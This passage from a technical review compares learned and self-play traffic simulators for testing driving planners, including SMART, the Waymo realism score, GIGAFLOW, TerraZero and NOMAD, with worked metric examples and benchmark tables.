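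In simulation, SMART uses these probabilities to pick a token for every car, moves the cars, adds each token to its car's history and predicts again. Sixteen rounds produce eight seconds of traffic, and each round takes less than 10 milliseconds on average.

In the merge described earlier, the IDM follower reacts too late. SMART would receive the merging car's movements from the start, so it can slow the follower sooner, or speed it up to close the gap, if drivers in the recordings did so. Hagedorn and colleagues always choose the most probable token, which makes their tests repeatable. But every simulated driver then does the most typical thing, and the distracted or pushy minority that Montali and colleagues wanted to include may disappear.

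Like other imitation learners, SMART can compound its own errors in closed loop. To prepare it for this, Wu and colleagues add noise during training by sometimes replacing the best-matching token with another close one and training the model to continue from the slightly wrong position.

A later method, CAT-K, fine-tunes SMART on its own simulated drives but keeps each drive close to the recording, so the recording can still serve as the training target. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForSim* that such training typically follows only the most likely way a scene could unfold, which makes it hard for the model to capture the variety of real traffic.

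Diffusion models are the main alternative to token-based models. They start with random noise in place of everyone's future movements and remove it in steps until plausible paths remain. VBD, one of the models available in TeraSim-World, does this for all the cars jointly. *MDG* (2025) ran VBD with five steps. Engineers can steer a diffusion model towards a chosen outcome, such as a car cutting in front of the ego vehicle, more easily than a token-based one. However, a joint plan several seconds long includes a guess about what the ego vehicle will do, and if the planner does something else, the simulator has to generate a new plan.

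### Scoring realism

Researchers usually compare these models by their realism score in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). Waymo held the competition from 2023 to 2025. There is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement from a scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, without seeing what really happened.

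Each scene has only one recorded outcome, so Waymo cannot compare the simulated range of behaviour with the real range directly. Instead, it calculates how likely the recorded outcome is, judging by the 32 simulations. It does this separately for several features:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the same two measures for turning.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest road user, and time to collision.
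- **Map compliance:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and, since 2025, running red lights.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) points out that WOSAC's metric groups largely overlap with what the nuPlan score measures. However, WOSAC rewards a model for matching the recorded driving, whether or not that driving was good, while nuPlan rewards good driving.

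Take the speed of one car. Eight seconds contain 80 steps, so 32 simulations give 2,560 simulated speeds. Waymo's software sorts them into a histogram, and the share of values in each bin serves as a probability. The car's score for speed is then:

speed score = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₈₀) / 80]

Here p₁ is the probability of the bin containing the car's recorded speed at the first step, p₂ is the same for the second step, and so on. Suppose the recorded car drove at 8–10 m/s for 60 steps and at 6–8 m/s for 20. If half of the simulated speeds fall in the faster bin and 30% in the slower one, the score is 0.5^0.75 × 0.3^0.25, or 0.44.

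If the simulated car never slows down, the faster bin has a probability of 1 and the slower one is empty. The software gives empty bins a tiny probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If that probability is 0.001, the score would be 0.18. A model therefore scores better if its simulations cover several plausible speeds than if they all use the same one. Even 32 exact copies of the recording would score only 0.57, because the histogram pools all the time steps. For the same reason, the score would not change if the simulated car slowed down at the start of the scene when the real one slowed down at the end.

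Collisions are simpler, because the car either collides in a simulation or does not. If the recorded car did not collide and the simulated one collides in 4 of 32 runs, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is 28/32, or 0.875.

The overall score is a weighted average over features and scenes. Collisions and leaving the road each count for 25%, and the four motion features together count for 20% (Cornelisse, *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*). Four crashes in 32 runs therefore lower a model's score by about 0.03. That is more than twice the spread among the nine recent models compared in *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026), which score between 0.773 and 0.787.

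Waymo has revised the features several times, so scores from different years are not comparable. On the 2024 version, SMART scored 0.759 and VBD 0.720, while *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO's rule-based cars. Increasing SMART's size from 7 million to 101 million parameters raised its score only from 0.759 to 0.761.

Small differences near the top of the leaderboard may mean very little. Cornelisse checked 5,000 Waymo scenes and found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The recordings show ordinary driving, so nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never crashed or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

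Someone who wants simulated traffic to include human mistakes could accept a realism score that penalises perfect driving, but not one that penalises failure to reproduce labelling errors. A higher score also does not guarantee fewer collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a fine-tuned version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies trained by self-play.

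### Reacting to an unfamiliar planner

A planner under test needs traffic that responds to what it does, but WOSAC does not check whether traffic models provide this. Entrants simulate both the ego vehicle and the other cars, and Waymo's *Sim Agents* page requires separate models for the two so that the traffic model could in principle work with a new planner. But the entrant supplies both models and usually trains them on the same recordings, so the ego vehicle is unlikely to do anything the traffic model has not seen. Montali and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that testing with planners outside the entrants' control would be valuable.

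The recordings also show only how people responded to what the recorded car did, not how they would have responded if the car had braked later or turned the other way. A model has to infer those responses from other scenes.

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they don't control the ego vehicle. They ran 4,393 Waymo scenes twice, first with the model driving every car, then with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path while the model drove the rest. They counted the model as confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second run.

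| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes where the model was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots by the usual measure but twice as likely to be confused. In one recorded scene, the human driver stopped for a yellow light. When TrafficBots controlled every car, it drove the ego vehicle through the junction instead. When the ego vehicle repeated the human's stop, the simulated car behind did not react and hit it. A planner trained in such traffic and penalized for every crash could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

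Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. TrafficBots and GUMP train by controlling all the cars in a scene at once, so they come to depend on that control. SMART trains on recorded histories, in which it does not determine what the other cars do. Training TrafficBots with about a tenth of the cars following their recordings cut its confusion rate from 16.7% to 7.2% and barely changed its realism score.

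SMART's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the ego vehicle still drove exactly as a human had, and a planner under test may drive quite differently. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, therefore gave the ego vehicle new paths in 2,636 nuPlan scenes. It might change lanes where the human had not, take another turn or slow down early. They generated the paths with Diffusion Planner and kept those that were physically possible, stayed on the road and forced other drivers to respond. They checked the final selection by hand.

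They also ran the models in the usual way, with each model driving the ego vehicle too. The table gives the number of simulated cars that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault, per 100 scenes.

| Traffic model | Model also drives the ego vehicle | Ego vehicle takes a new path |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 98.3 |
| CTG (diffusion) | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| MTR (motion prediction) | 7.8 | 14.6 |
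| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 1.0 | 14.3 |

All the learned models avoided many of the collisions that log replay caused, so they do react. But SMART's collisions rose elevenfold when it no longer controlled the ego vehicle. Some of that increase comes from the scenes, because Zhang and colleagues chose paths that create conflicts, so comparing the models is more informative. MTR matched the recordings much less closely than SMART but had almost the same number of collisions on the new paths, though more near misses. Fine-tuning with CAT-K made SMART more realistic but did not improve its reactions.

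Zhang and colleagues did not test IDM cars, so their results cannot show whether learned traffic reacts better than the rule-based traffic it is meant to replace. IDM would probably do badly when the ego vehicle cuts in from the side, and better when the ego vehicle brakes early in the same lane.

Tuning a model for WOSAC may make it react worse to the ego vehicle. Montali and colleagues found that one model's realism score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice. Frequent replanning gives errors more chances to build up. But Zhang and colleagues found that models generally reacted better when they replanned more than once a second, because they had more recent information about what the ego vehicle was doing.

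Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried to improve traffic models by giving them more information. Most models receive only boxes for road users and lines for lanes, so their input omits the wall or hedge that makes a driver slow down at a blind corner. Their system, AutoWorld, learns from laser scans to predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied over the next few seconds, and a diffusion model uses this forecast to move the cars.

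Outside planners then drove the ego vehicle in nuPlan scenes. With a rule-based planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic and 34.5% in the traffic of Nexus, an earlier diffusion model. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. But AutoWorld's cars spent about 13% of the time off the road in these tests, compared with 6% when AutoWorld also drove the ego vehicle.

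These figures show that learned traffic models can differ by a factor of three in how well they handle an outside planner. The test compared AutoWorld only with Nexus, so it does not show how AutoWorld compares with SMART or IDM. A lower collision rate also does not always mean more realistic traffic, since IDM cars that brake for everything would avoid many crashes too.

### Cities without recordings

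The most serious objection to learned traffic for the simulators considered here is that a town known only from OpenStreetMap has no recordings to train the model on. SMART also needs one second of past movement to start each scene, and AutoWorld needs laser scans as well.

Supporters can reply that driving is similar enough between cities for a model trained in one to work in another. The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained SMART only on nuPlan and tested it on Waymo scenes from different places. It scored 0.721, compared with 0.759 for the version trained on Waymo data. If a town without recordings would otherwise use SUMO, which scored 0.653, the transferred model kept nearly two-thirds of the Waymo-trained version's advantage over it.

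Some of the loss may come from the data rather than the driving. Wu and colleagues suspect that the two datasets record positions and headings with different accuracy, which would lower the scores for motion. On the other hand, the difference in where the cars went is larger than the realism score suggests. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated ones rose from 1.4 m to 2.6 m.

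SMART divides lanes into standard pieces called road tokens, which seem to lose a little detail in familiar places but help a great deal in new ones. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model on Waymo, it scored 0.851 for map compliance with road tokens and 0.857 without them. When they trained it on nuPlan and tested it on Waymo, it scored 0.797 with road tokens and 0.603 without them.

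SMART's road tokens may also help with maps converted from OpenStreetMap, since a converted lane that bends slightly differently from the real one may still get the same tokens. But tokens cannot restore a missing turn lane or correct a wrong connection at a junction, and SMART would send its cars along whatever lanes the converter produced. Both nuPlan and Waymo have detailed lane-level maps, so Wu and colleagues' experiment tested a change of city but not a drop in map quality.

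The recorded data also covered a narrow range of places. All of the Waymo scenes and three of nuPlan's four cities are in the United States. A model trained on these recordings would have no examples of how drivers in Naples behave at a roundabout. Extra training on Waymo data raised the transferred model's scores for interaction and map compliance slightly above those of the model trained on Waymo alone, but such training is not possible for a town without recordings.

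WOSAC's realism score also does not measure whether SMART can provide traffic for longer simulations. WOSAC simulations last eight seconds and ignore any car that appears after the start. A planner trained to drive across a town needs many minutes of traffic in which cars enter, leave and head for destinations.

TeraSim-World's tests do not establish how well SMART drives on lanes converted from OpenStreetMap. Researchers could test this in the nuPlan cities, which OpenStreetMap also covers, by replacing the detailed lanes with converted ones, keeping the same recordings, and measuring how far SMART's realism score falls.

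## The case for self-play on maps without human data

Supporters of self-play think a policy will learn to drive among people without recordings of real drivers if it has a map, a reward and enough simulated practice against varied copies of itself. Much of human driving follows from aims that nearly all drivers share, such as arriving soon and not crashing. If simulated drivers have the same aims on similar streets, they may learn to merge, queue and give way on their own.

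Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and chess. But *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an optimal strategy. Driving, however, also depends on shared conventions. Traffic flows equally well whether everyone keeps left or right, so copies of one policy could settle on a convention that people don't follow.

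### How GIGAFLOW trains a driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, a self-play system built at Apple. It stretches, skews and mirrors CARLA's eight synthetic towns, which have 136 km of road, to make 128 variants. In each simulated world, it places up to 150 road users at random and gives each a destination, often with a few waypoints, without scripting their encounters.

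At each step, a road user receives its own speed and position in the lane, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users. It then picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes its forward and sideways acceleration by a set amount. A single neural network makes this choice for every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and PPO trains the network on all their experience together. Most of that experience is uneventful driving from which the network has little left to learn, so the system discards about 80% of it and keeps the steps where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This more than doubles the training speed.

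A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

The amount of training matters a great deal. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided crashing, but only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, they all merged reliably.

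### One policy, many drivers

Copies of a policy would normally all drive alike. GIGAFLOW makes them differ by varying what each one is rewarded for:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the reward term for one event, such as reaching a waypoint, colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, and each w is that term's weight. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws new weights for every road user and includes them in the network's input. This technique, called reward conditioning, trains one network to drive in many styles. An engineer can later pick a style by setting the weights, without retraining.

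Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained similar policies and report the exact reward values in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). A driver gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for a collision, where v is the speed in m/s and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.05 loses only 0.1, so it may accept a crash to reach the next waypoint sooner.

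In GIGAFLOW, each driver sees its own weights but not other drivers', which might prevent overfitting to a single kind of opponent. In the merge described earlier, an IDM follower always brakes, so cutting in is always worthwhile. Suppose instead that the merging driver cannot tell whether the driver behind it is careful, that cutting in saves time worth 0.05 points, and that a crash loses 2 points. Cutting in is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 40 followers fail to brake. If more do, the merging driver has to leave a bigger gap or watch how the follower behaves before cutting in.

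GIGAFLOW also adds erratic drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

Different weights produce different driving, but the range of driving styles is narrower than the range of weights. In the Tartu experiments, 49% of collisions involved a driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of all pairs of vehicles include such a driver. But raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference.

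The drivers also remain versions of one network. *CounterPlay* (2026) reports that a reward-conditioned policy still had trouble yielding and finishing its routes in time after 100 billion steps of self-play. The paper tested the policy on BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues built to check whether such policies can handle other kinds of traffic.

Reward conditioning is a form of domain randomisation, in which developers vary a simulator's properties so widely that the real world should fall within the range. GIGAFLOW also varies the size of each vehicle, its response to throttle and steering (from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal) and the timing of traffic lights. In a fifth of episodes it switches the lights off.

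Varying vehicle dynamics during training can determine whether a policy transfers at all. Sisask and colleagues changed each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles have more complex physics. GIGAFLOW gives its network the exact dynamics values for the vehicle it controls. Sisask and colleagues' policies don't receive these values, and a planner in an unfamiliar car wouldn't have them either.

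### GIGAFLOW's results

GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on Val14 with IDM traffic, compared with about 92 for PDM-Closed, without training on any nuPlan map or recording. The same network also beat specialised planners in CARLA and in Waymax, a simulator based on the Waymo dataset. It also handled Singapore's left-hand traffic, perhaps because a mirrored CARLA town has left-hand traffic.

The policy had 15 collisions in the 1,118 Val14 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame none of them on its driving. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the ego vehicle. In four others, a replayed pedestrian walked into the ego vehicle. In the remaining two, another vehicle had broken a traffic-light rule.

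"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers". The scenes start from recordings of human traffic, but in both nuPlan and Waymax the other cars then follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The results show that a policy trained in synthetic towns can handle real street layouts and a traffic model it did not train with, but not how it would perform among people.

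GIGAFLOW's best-known figure is 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. To measure this, the team reduced random noise in the vehicle dynamics, let the policy act more often, and set every road user's reward weights to prioritize safety. For reference, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers. But the GIGAFLOW policy shared the road with copies of itself that also prioritized safety, not with the drunk and distracted people US drivers encounter.

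### Real maps and scripted road users

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object that GIGAFLOW's synthetic towns lack much of what drivers meet on real streets, such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Their simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, uses lane-level maps from nuPlan, Waymo and CARLA. They trained the policies they report without recorded driving. The simulator places cars, trucks and buses of random sizes on the map, and its truck model includes sideways forces on the tyres, which simple bicycle models leave out.

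Scripts add the rest of the scene by closing lanes with cones, parking vehicles along the kerb, placing wrecks, and sending pedestrians across the road both at and away from crossings. TerraZero also has three kinds of signal controller. One follows a standard American timing plan, another gives each approach a green light in turn, and the default changes every light independently. Under the default, crossing roads can both have green, so a policy cannot rely on a green light to mean that the junction is clear.

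Some scripted cars drive by IDM in a cautious, normal or assertive mode, and others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. These cars break the symmetry of self-play. Two copies of a policy share the same learned behavior, so when they meet at a narrow gap, they could settle on an odd convention that works only because both follow it. Scripted cars do not follow that convention, so the policy has to learn behavior that works with them as well as with its own copies.

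One trained policy ranked first on both Val14 and InterPlan. The table compares it with other planners, including SPDM, a version of PDM-Closed that can consider more candidate trajectories.

| Planner | Val14, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | – |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | 91.6 | 63.7 |
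| Diffusion Planner | 82.7 | 25.8 |

TerraZero beats GIGAFLOW by a large margin on InterPlan, though its 0.4-point lead on Val14 means little. On a larger, 335-scene InterPlan set, it scored 71.3 and lost more points for slow progress than for crashes. Its network has only about 3.5 million parameters, so Wu, Rangesh and colleagues credit the varied training scenes for the result.

However, those scenes resemble the tests. The policy trained on maps of the nuPlan cities, among IDM cars, with construction zones and jaywalkers, which InterPlan also contains. The developers also set its reward weights separately for each benchmark. TerraZero is therefore good evidence that a planner can learn to handle rare situations without human examples. GIGAFLOW's result is more informative about how a planner handles unfamiliar maps and traffic.

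In a separate experiment, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues tested how much the training map matters. They trained five policies for a shorter time, each on a different set of maps, and tested them all on Waymo and the four nuPlan cities. One policy trained only in Las Vegas and another only in five CARLA towns. Yet the five policies' average realism scores ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731, and their average safety scores from 0.722 to 0.740.

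In Singapore, a self-play policy trained only on nuPlan's US cities scored 0.747 for realism, and one trained on all four cities scored 0.748. UrbanDriver, the imitation planner described earlier, had a nuPlan score two-thirds lower in Singapore than in Las Vegas. The realism and nuPlan scores measure different things, and each realism score comes from only about 100 scenes, but self-play seems to depend much less on the training city.

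TerraZero can also supply the traffic, using a larger network that Wu, Rangesh and colleagues trained to control vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. On the 2023 version of the WOSAC realism score, this network reached 0.632, against 0.619 for GIGAFLOW. A policy that never moves scores 0.501 and the recorded drivers score 0.722, so both systems cover only a little over half of the distance between those two scores.

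On the 2024 version, TerraZero's vehicles scored 0.740, compared with 0.720 for SMART and 0.766 for SMART with CAT-K on the same scenes. TerraZero's vehicles had a collision rate of 0.6%, compared with 6% for SMART with CAT-K. But the closest of their 32 simulated paths was on average 6.1 m from the recorded one, compared with 1.5 m for SMART with CAT-K. TerraZero's vehicles resemble human drivers more in avoiding crashes than in how they accelerate or where they go.

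Its pedestrians and cyclists were less realistic, scoring 0.688. *SHRED* (2026), which also trains without human data, gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separate rewards and ways of choosing goals, as well as separate dynamics. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies that only maximise a reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, so it anchors self-play to a model of human driving.

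It is not clear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled only the ego vehicle during training with one that also controlled up to ten of its neighbours. The self-play version received twice as many training updates but had no consistent advantage in six closed-loop tests. A policy may therefore benefit more from varied practice than from practice against copies of itself. However, ten neighbours is a small number compared with the up to 150 agents in GIGAFLOW.

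### From object positions to camera images

These self-play policies take object-level input, not camera images. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) transfers their driving skill to a student policy that uses a camera. It first trains a teacher through 2.4 billion km of self-play in TerraZero. The teacher turns the road and the other road users into two lists of numbers, which its last layers use to choose an action. The student keeps those layers but learns to produce the lists from an image.

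To train the student, they use 1.83 million nuPlan camera frames, each paired with the positions of the road and road users at that moment. One part of the penalty compares the student's actions with the teacher's:

action penalty = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p is the probability the teacher gives each action and q is the probability the student gives it. If the teacher would brake with probability 0.8 and coast with 0.2, a student that gives each 0.5 has a penalty of 0.19. If the student moves to 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.03. A second part of the penalty encourages the student to treat two scenes as similar if the teacher does. Neither part uses the human driver's path.

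Xiong and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders recorded real streets. The student matched or exceeded earlier camera-based planners, even though it had trained on images from a different dataset. The method still needs labeled camera recordings of real driving, but not necessarily from the town where the planner will operate. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes policies that instead learn from rendered images during self-play.

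### OpenGigaflow and traffic that does not react

Apple did not release GIGAFLOW's code. In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues published an open-source system with similar performance (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*), after a year of work at the car-parts supplier Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University. It trains only on CARLA maps, and its network has 3.8 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps. At the reported speed, a trillion training steps would take about nine days on one GPU.

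In self-play, the policy drives about 680,000 km, or three simulated years, between infractions, meaning a collision or leaving the road. Charraut and colleagues warn that this figure does not show generalisation, because the policy drives on its training maps among the agents it trained with. They therefore also tested it on nuPlan, without any training there:

| Planner | Val14, IDM traffic | Val14, log replay | Change with log replay |
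|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGigaflow (self-play) | 91.8 | 87.5 | −4.3 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.1 | 93.9 | +0.8 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.1 | 92.8 | +0.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 82.7 | 89.6 | +6.9 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 76.1 | 84.6 | +8.5 |

With IDM traffic, OpenGigaflow nearly matches planners built for nuPlan, but with log replay its score drops while theirs rise. OpenGigaflow may rely on other drivers to react, though this is an inference, not a finding of the developers. In self-play, nearly every car it meets also acts to avoid a crash, whereas a replayed car follows its recorded path regardless.

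The Tartu experiments give this idea some support. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was oncoming. The policy's car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved to resolve the standoff. Sisask and colleagues list over-reliance on others' cooperation as one of their policies' main failures.

Other explanations are possible. Diffusion Planner and PlanTF imitate human drivers, so they tend to stay near the recorded path, where replayed traffic leaves room for them. PDM-Closed is fitted to nuPlan's scoring rule, and the CaRL version in the table was tuned for nuPlan. CaRL also trained among reactive cars without losing points in log replay, so reactive training traffic cannot be the whole cause. The number of at-fault collisions in each mode would be more informative than the total score. The GIGAFLOW and TerraZero papers do not report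 a log-replay score on Val14, so it is unknown whether those systems have the same weakness.

### Traffic rules that copies do not teach each other

Sisask and colleagues wanted a planner for real roads in Tartu, so they trained two policies on a detailed city map containing 436 km of lanes. The better one, a small transformer, completed more of its routes in CARLA than the other but broke many traffic rules. On one set of test routes, it scored 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. They then studied what had gone wrong.

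The Tartu simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line on red, but the line covered only the incoming lane, so some policies learned to drive around the end of it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations reviewed. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changed.

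Right of way was a deeper problem. In 63 scenes, the researchers put one copy of the policy on a main road and another on a side road, where it should give way. The two never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule that human drivers use. If such a planner pulled out of a side road in front of a human driver, avoiding a crash might depend on that driver slowing down.

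The policy was inconsistent with pedestrians too. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them but drove in front of them in 15% of scenes. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, but it often moved into the left-turn lane only one to three seconds before the turn.

More training might fix some of this. The transformer's training covered 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW, which ran few red lights or stop signs in CARLA. But GIGAFLOW's published reward has no term for right of way at an unsignalled junction either. If any arrangement that avoids crashes earns the same reward, more training gives the copies no incentive to follow the one in the local traffic code.

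### Self-play on OpenStreetMap roads

None of these systems was trained on raw OpenStreetMap data. GIGAFLOW and OpenGigaflow used CARLA's synthetic towns, TerraZero used CARLA and the lane-level maps of driving datasets, and the Tartu group used a high-definition map of its city. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues state that their simulator cannot use regions without lane-level maps, junction geometry and signal data. They also suggest that their policy's simple map input keeps it usable where the lane data are faulty, but they report no experiment that isolates this effect.

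The comparison of training maps is nevertheless encouraging for training on OpenStreetMap data. If five invented towns are almost as useful for training as hundreds of thousands of real scenes, the training map need not match any real street. A road converted from OpenStreetMap with the wrong number of lanes is still a plausible road to practise on. This is an inference, and it applies less well to errors that make a map inconsistent, such as a lane that leads nowhere.

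Even tiny map errors can affect self-play training. CARLA's map files contain gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide. Late in GIGAFLOW's training, these gaps caused most of the remaining off-road events, so GIGAFLOW had to count any point within 15 cm of the road as on it. Converted OpenStreetMap junctions probably contain larger faults, which a simulator would have to repair or tolerate.

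The map also matters after training. Every time it acts, GIGAFLOW's policy takes as input the positions of lanes and road edges, with the edges given as points about a metre apart. Such a policy could train in a town converted from OpenStreetMap, but on a real street it would still need accurate lanes and edges, either from a survey or from the car's own sensors.

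## The case for self-play anchored to human driving

Some researchers add a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play. Copies of one policy can develop habits that work with each other but not with people, as in the Tartu scenes where the car on the main road often gave way. On this view, self-play can teach a policy to reach its destination without crashing, and the recordings only need to show which of the many workable ways of driving people use. That should take much less data than learning to drive from recordings alone.

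### Choosing a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, demonstrated the idea with a simple traffic game. Ten agents move around a grid, and each gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, the agents all learned to keep left in some runs and all learned to keep right in others. An agent that had learned one convention scored badly among nine agents that had learned the other.

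They then gave a learner a few observations of the group it was about to join. Each observation paired a situation with the action a group member took in it, and training favoured policies that matched these actions. Twenty observations, two per agent, were enough for self-play to learn the correct side of the road, but far too few to learn the game by imitation alone.

Real traffic has many more conventions, such as how closely to follow and how small a gap to accept. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies of one policy may drive closer together than human reaction times would allow, because they meet only each other. They trained policies on 200 Waymo scenes with a small penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. In unfamiliar scenes with log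 replay, the penalty cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7%, which is still poor driving. When copies drove every car, collisions fell only from 8.9% to 6.4%. The human data therefore helped most where the other cars followed human paths, as the view predicts.

### How the anchor works

Training has two stages. First, imitation learning fits a policy to the human recordings. This policy, the anchor, then stays fixed while PPO trains the driving policy in self-play. Whenever the driving policy acts, the training software penalises it for differing from the anchor. The penalty is the one TerraTransfer uses to compare a student with its teacher, a sum of terms p ln(p/q), where p is now the anchor's probability for each action and q is the driving policy's. Its name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then maximises:

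PPO objective − λ × average penalty

The weight λ sets how strongly the anchor holds the policy.

Suppose the car ahead slows down, and the anchor brakes with probability 0.5 and coasts with probability 0.5. A driving policy that brakes with probability 0.25 has a penalty of 0.14. At 0.05 the penalty is 0.83, and if the policy never brakes, it is infinite. The penalty for new behaviour is smaller. If the anchor always coasts and the policy brakes a quarter of the time, the penalty is 0.29. The policy can therefore learn manoeuvres that the recorded drivers never needed, but it incurs a large penalty if it stops doing things they often did.

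### NOMAD: learning a new city from its map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, by researchers at Oxford, Delft and New York University, comes closest to testing whether a planner can adapt to a city from its map. Its method, NOMAD, first trains a policy to imitate human drivers in one nuPlan city, then trains it by self-play on the map of another, without using any recorded driving from the second city as examples. The main experiment transfers the policy from Boston to Singapore. It uses nuPlan's lane-level maps rather than OpenStreetMap, which usually lacks the lane data.

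A scenario generator fills each piece of the Singapore map with cars. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the lane centre lines and builds a graph of which lane leads to which.
2. It draws a traffic density at random from a distribution for the whole city and multiplies it by the total lane length to get the number of moving cars. It may add some stationary ones.
3. It places the cars at random along the lanes, at least 5 m or 1.2 seconds of driving apart. Moving cars start at 85% of the speed limit on average.
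4. It gives each moving car a goal, on average nine seconds' drive ahead at its starting speed, by following the lane graph.

The generator places four moving cars in a piece of map with 10 km of lanes and a density of 0.45 cars per kilometre, the average of the Singapore distribution. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, a typical car starts at about 12 m/s with a goal about 106 m away. The team generated eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of map, or 25,600 in all.

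The generator still depends slightly on recorded traffic. The team fitted the density distribution to vehicle counts from recorded Singapore scenes. The maps also lacked speed limits, so the team substituted the highest starting speed in each recorded scene. Someone adapting a planner to an unrecorded city would need traffic sensors or aerial images to estimate density, as well as the posted speed limits.

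The reward has only three terms: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. The driving policy starts as a copy of the Boston anchor, and a KL penalty (λ = 0.08) discourages it from diverging from that anchor. Training takes a billion steps, or 72 hours on one NVIDIA A100 GPU.

The team then tested the policy on 800 recorded Singapore scenes, with copies of it driving all the moving cars. The table gives the WOSAC realism score and the share of cars that reached their goal. NOMAD's results are ranges because the team kept several versions from different points in training, some of which reach more goals while others drive more like people.

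| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore without human data | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, with rounded actions | 88% | 0.806 |

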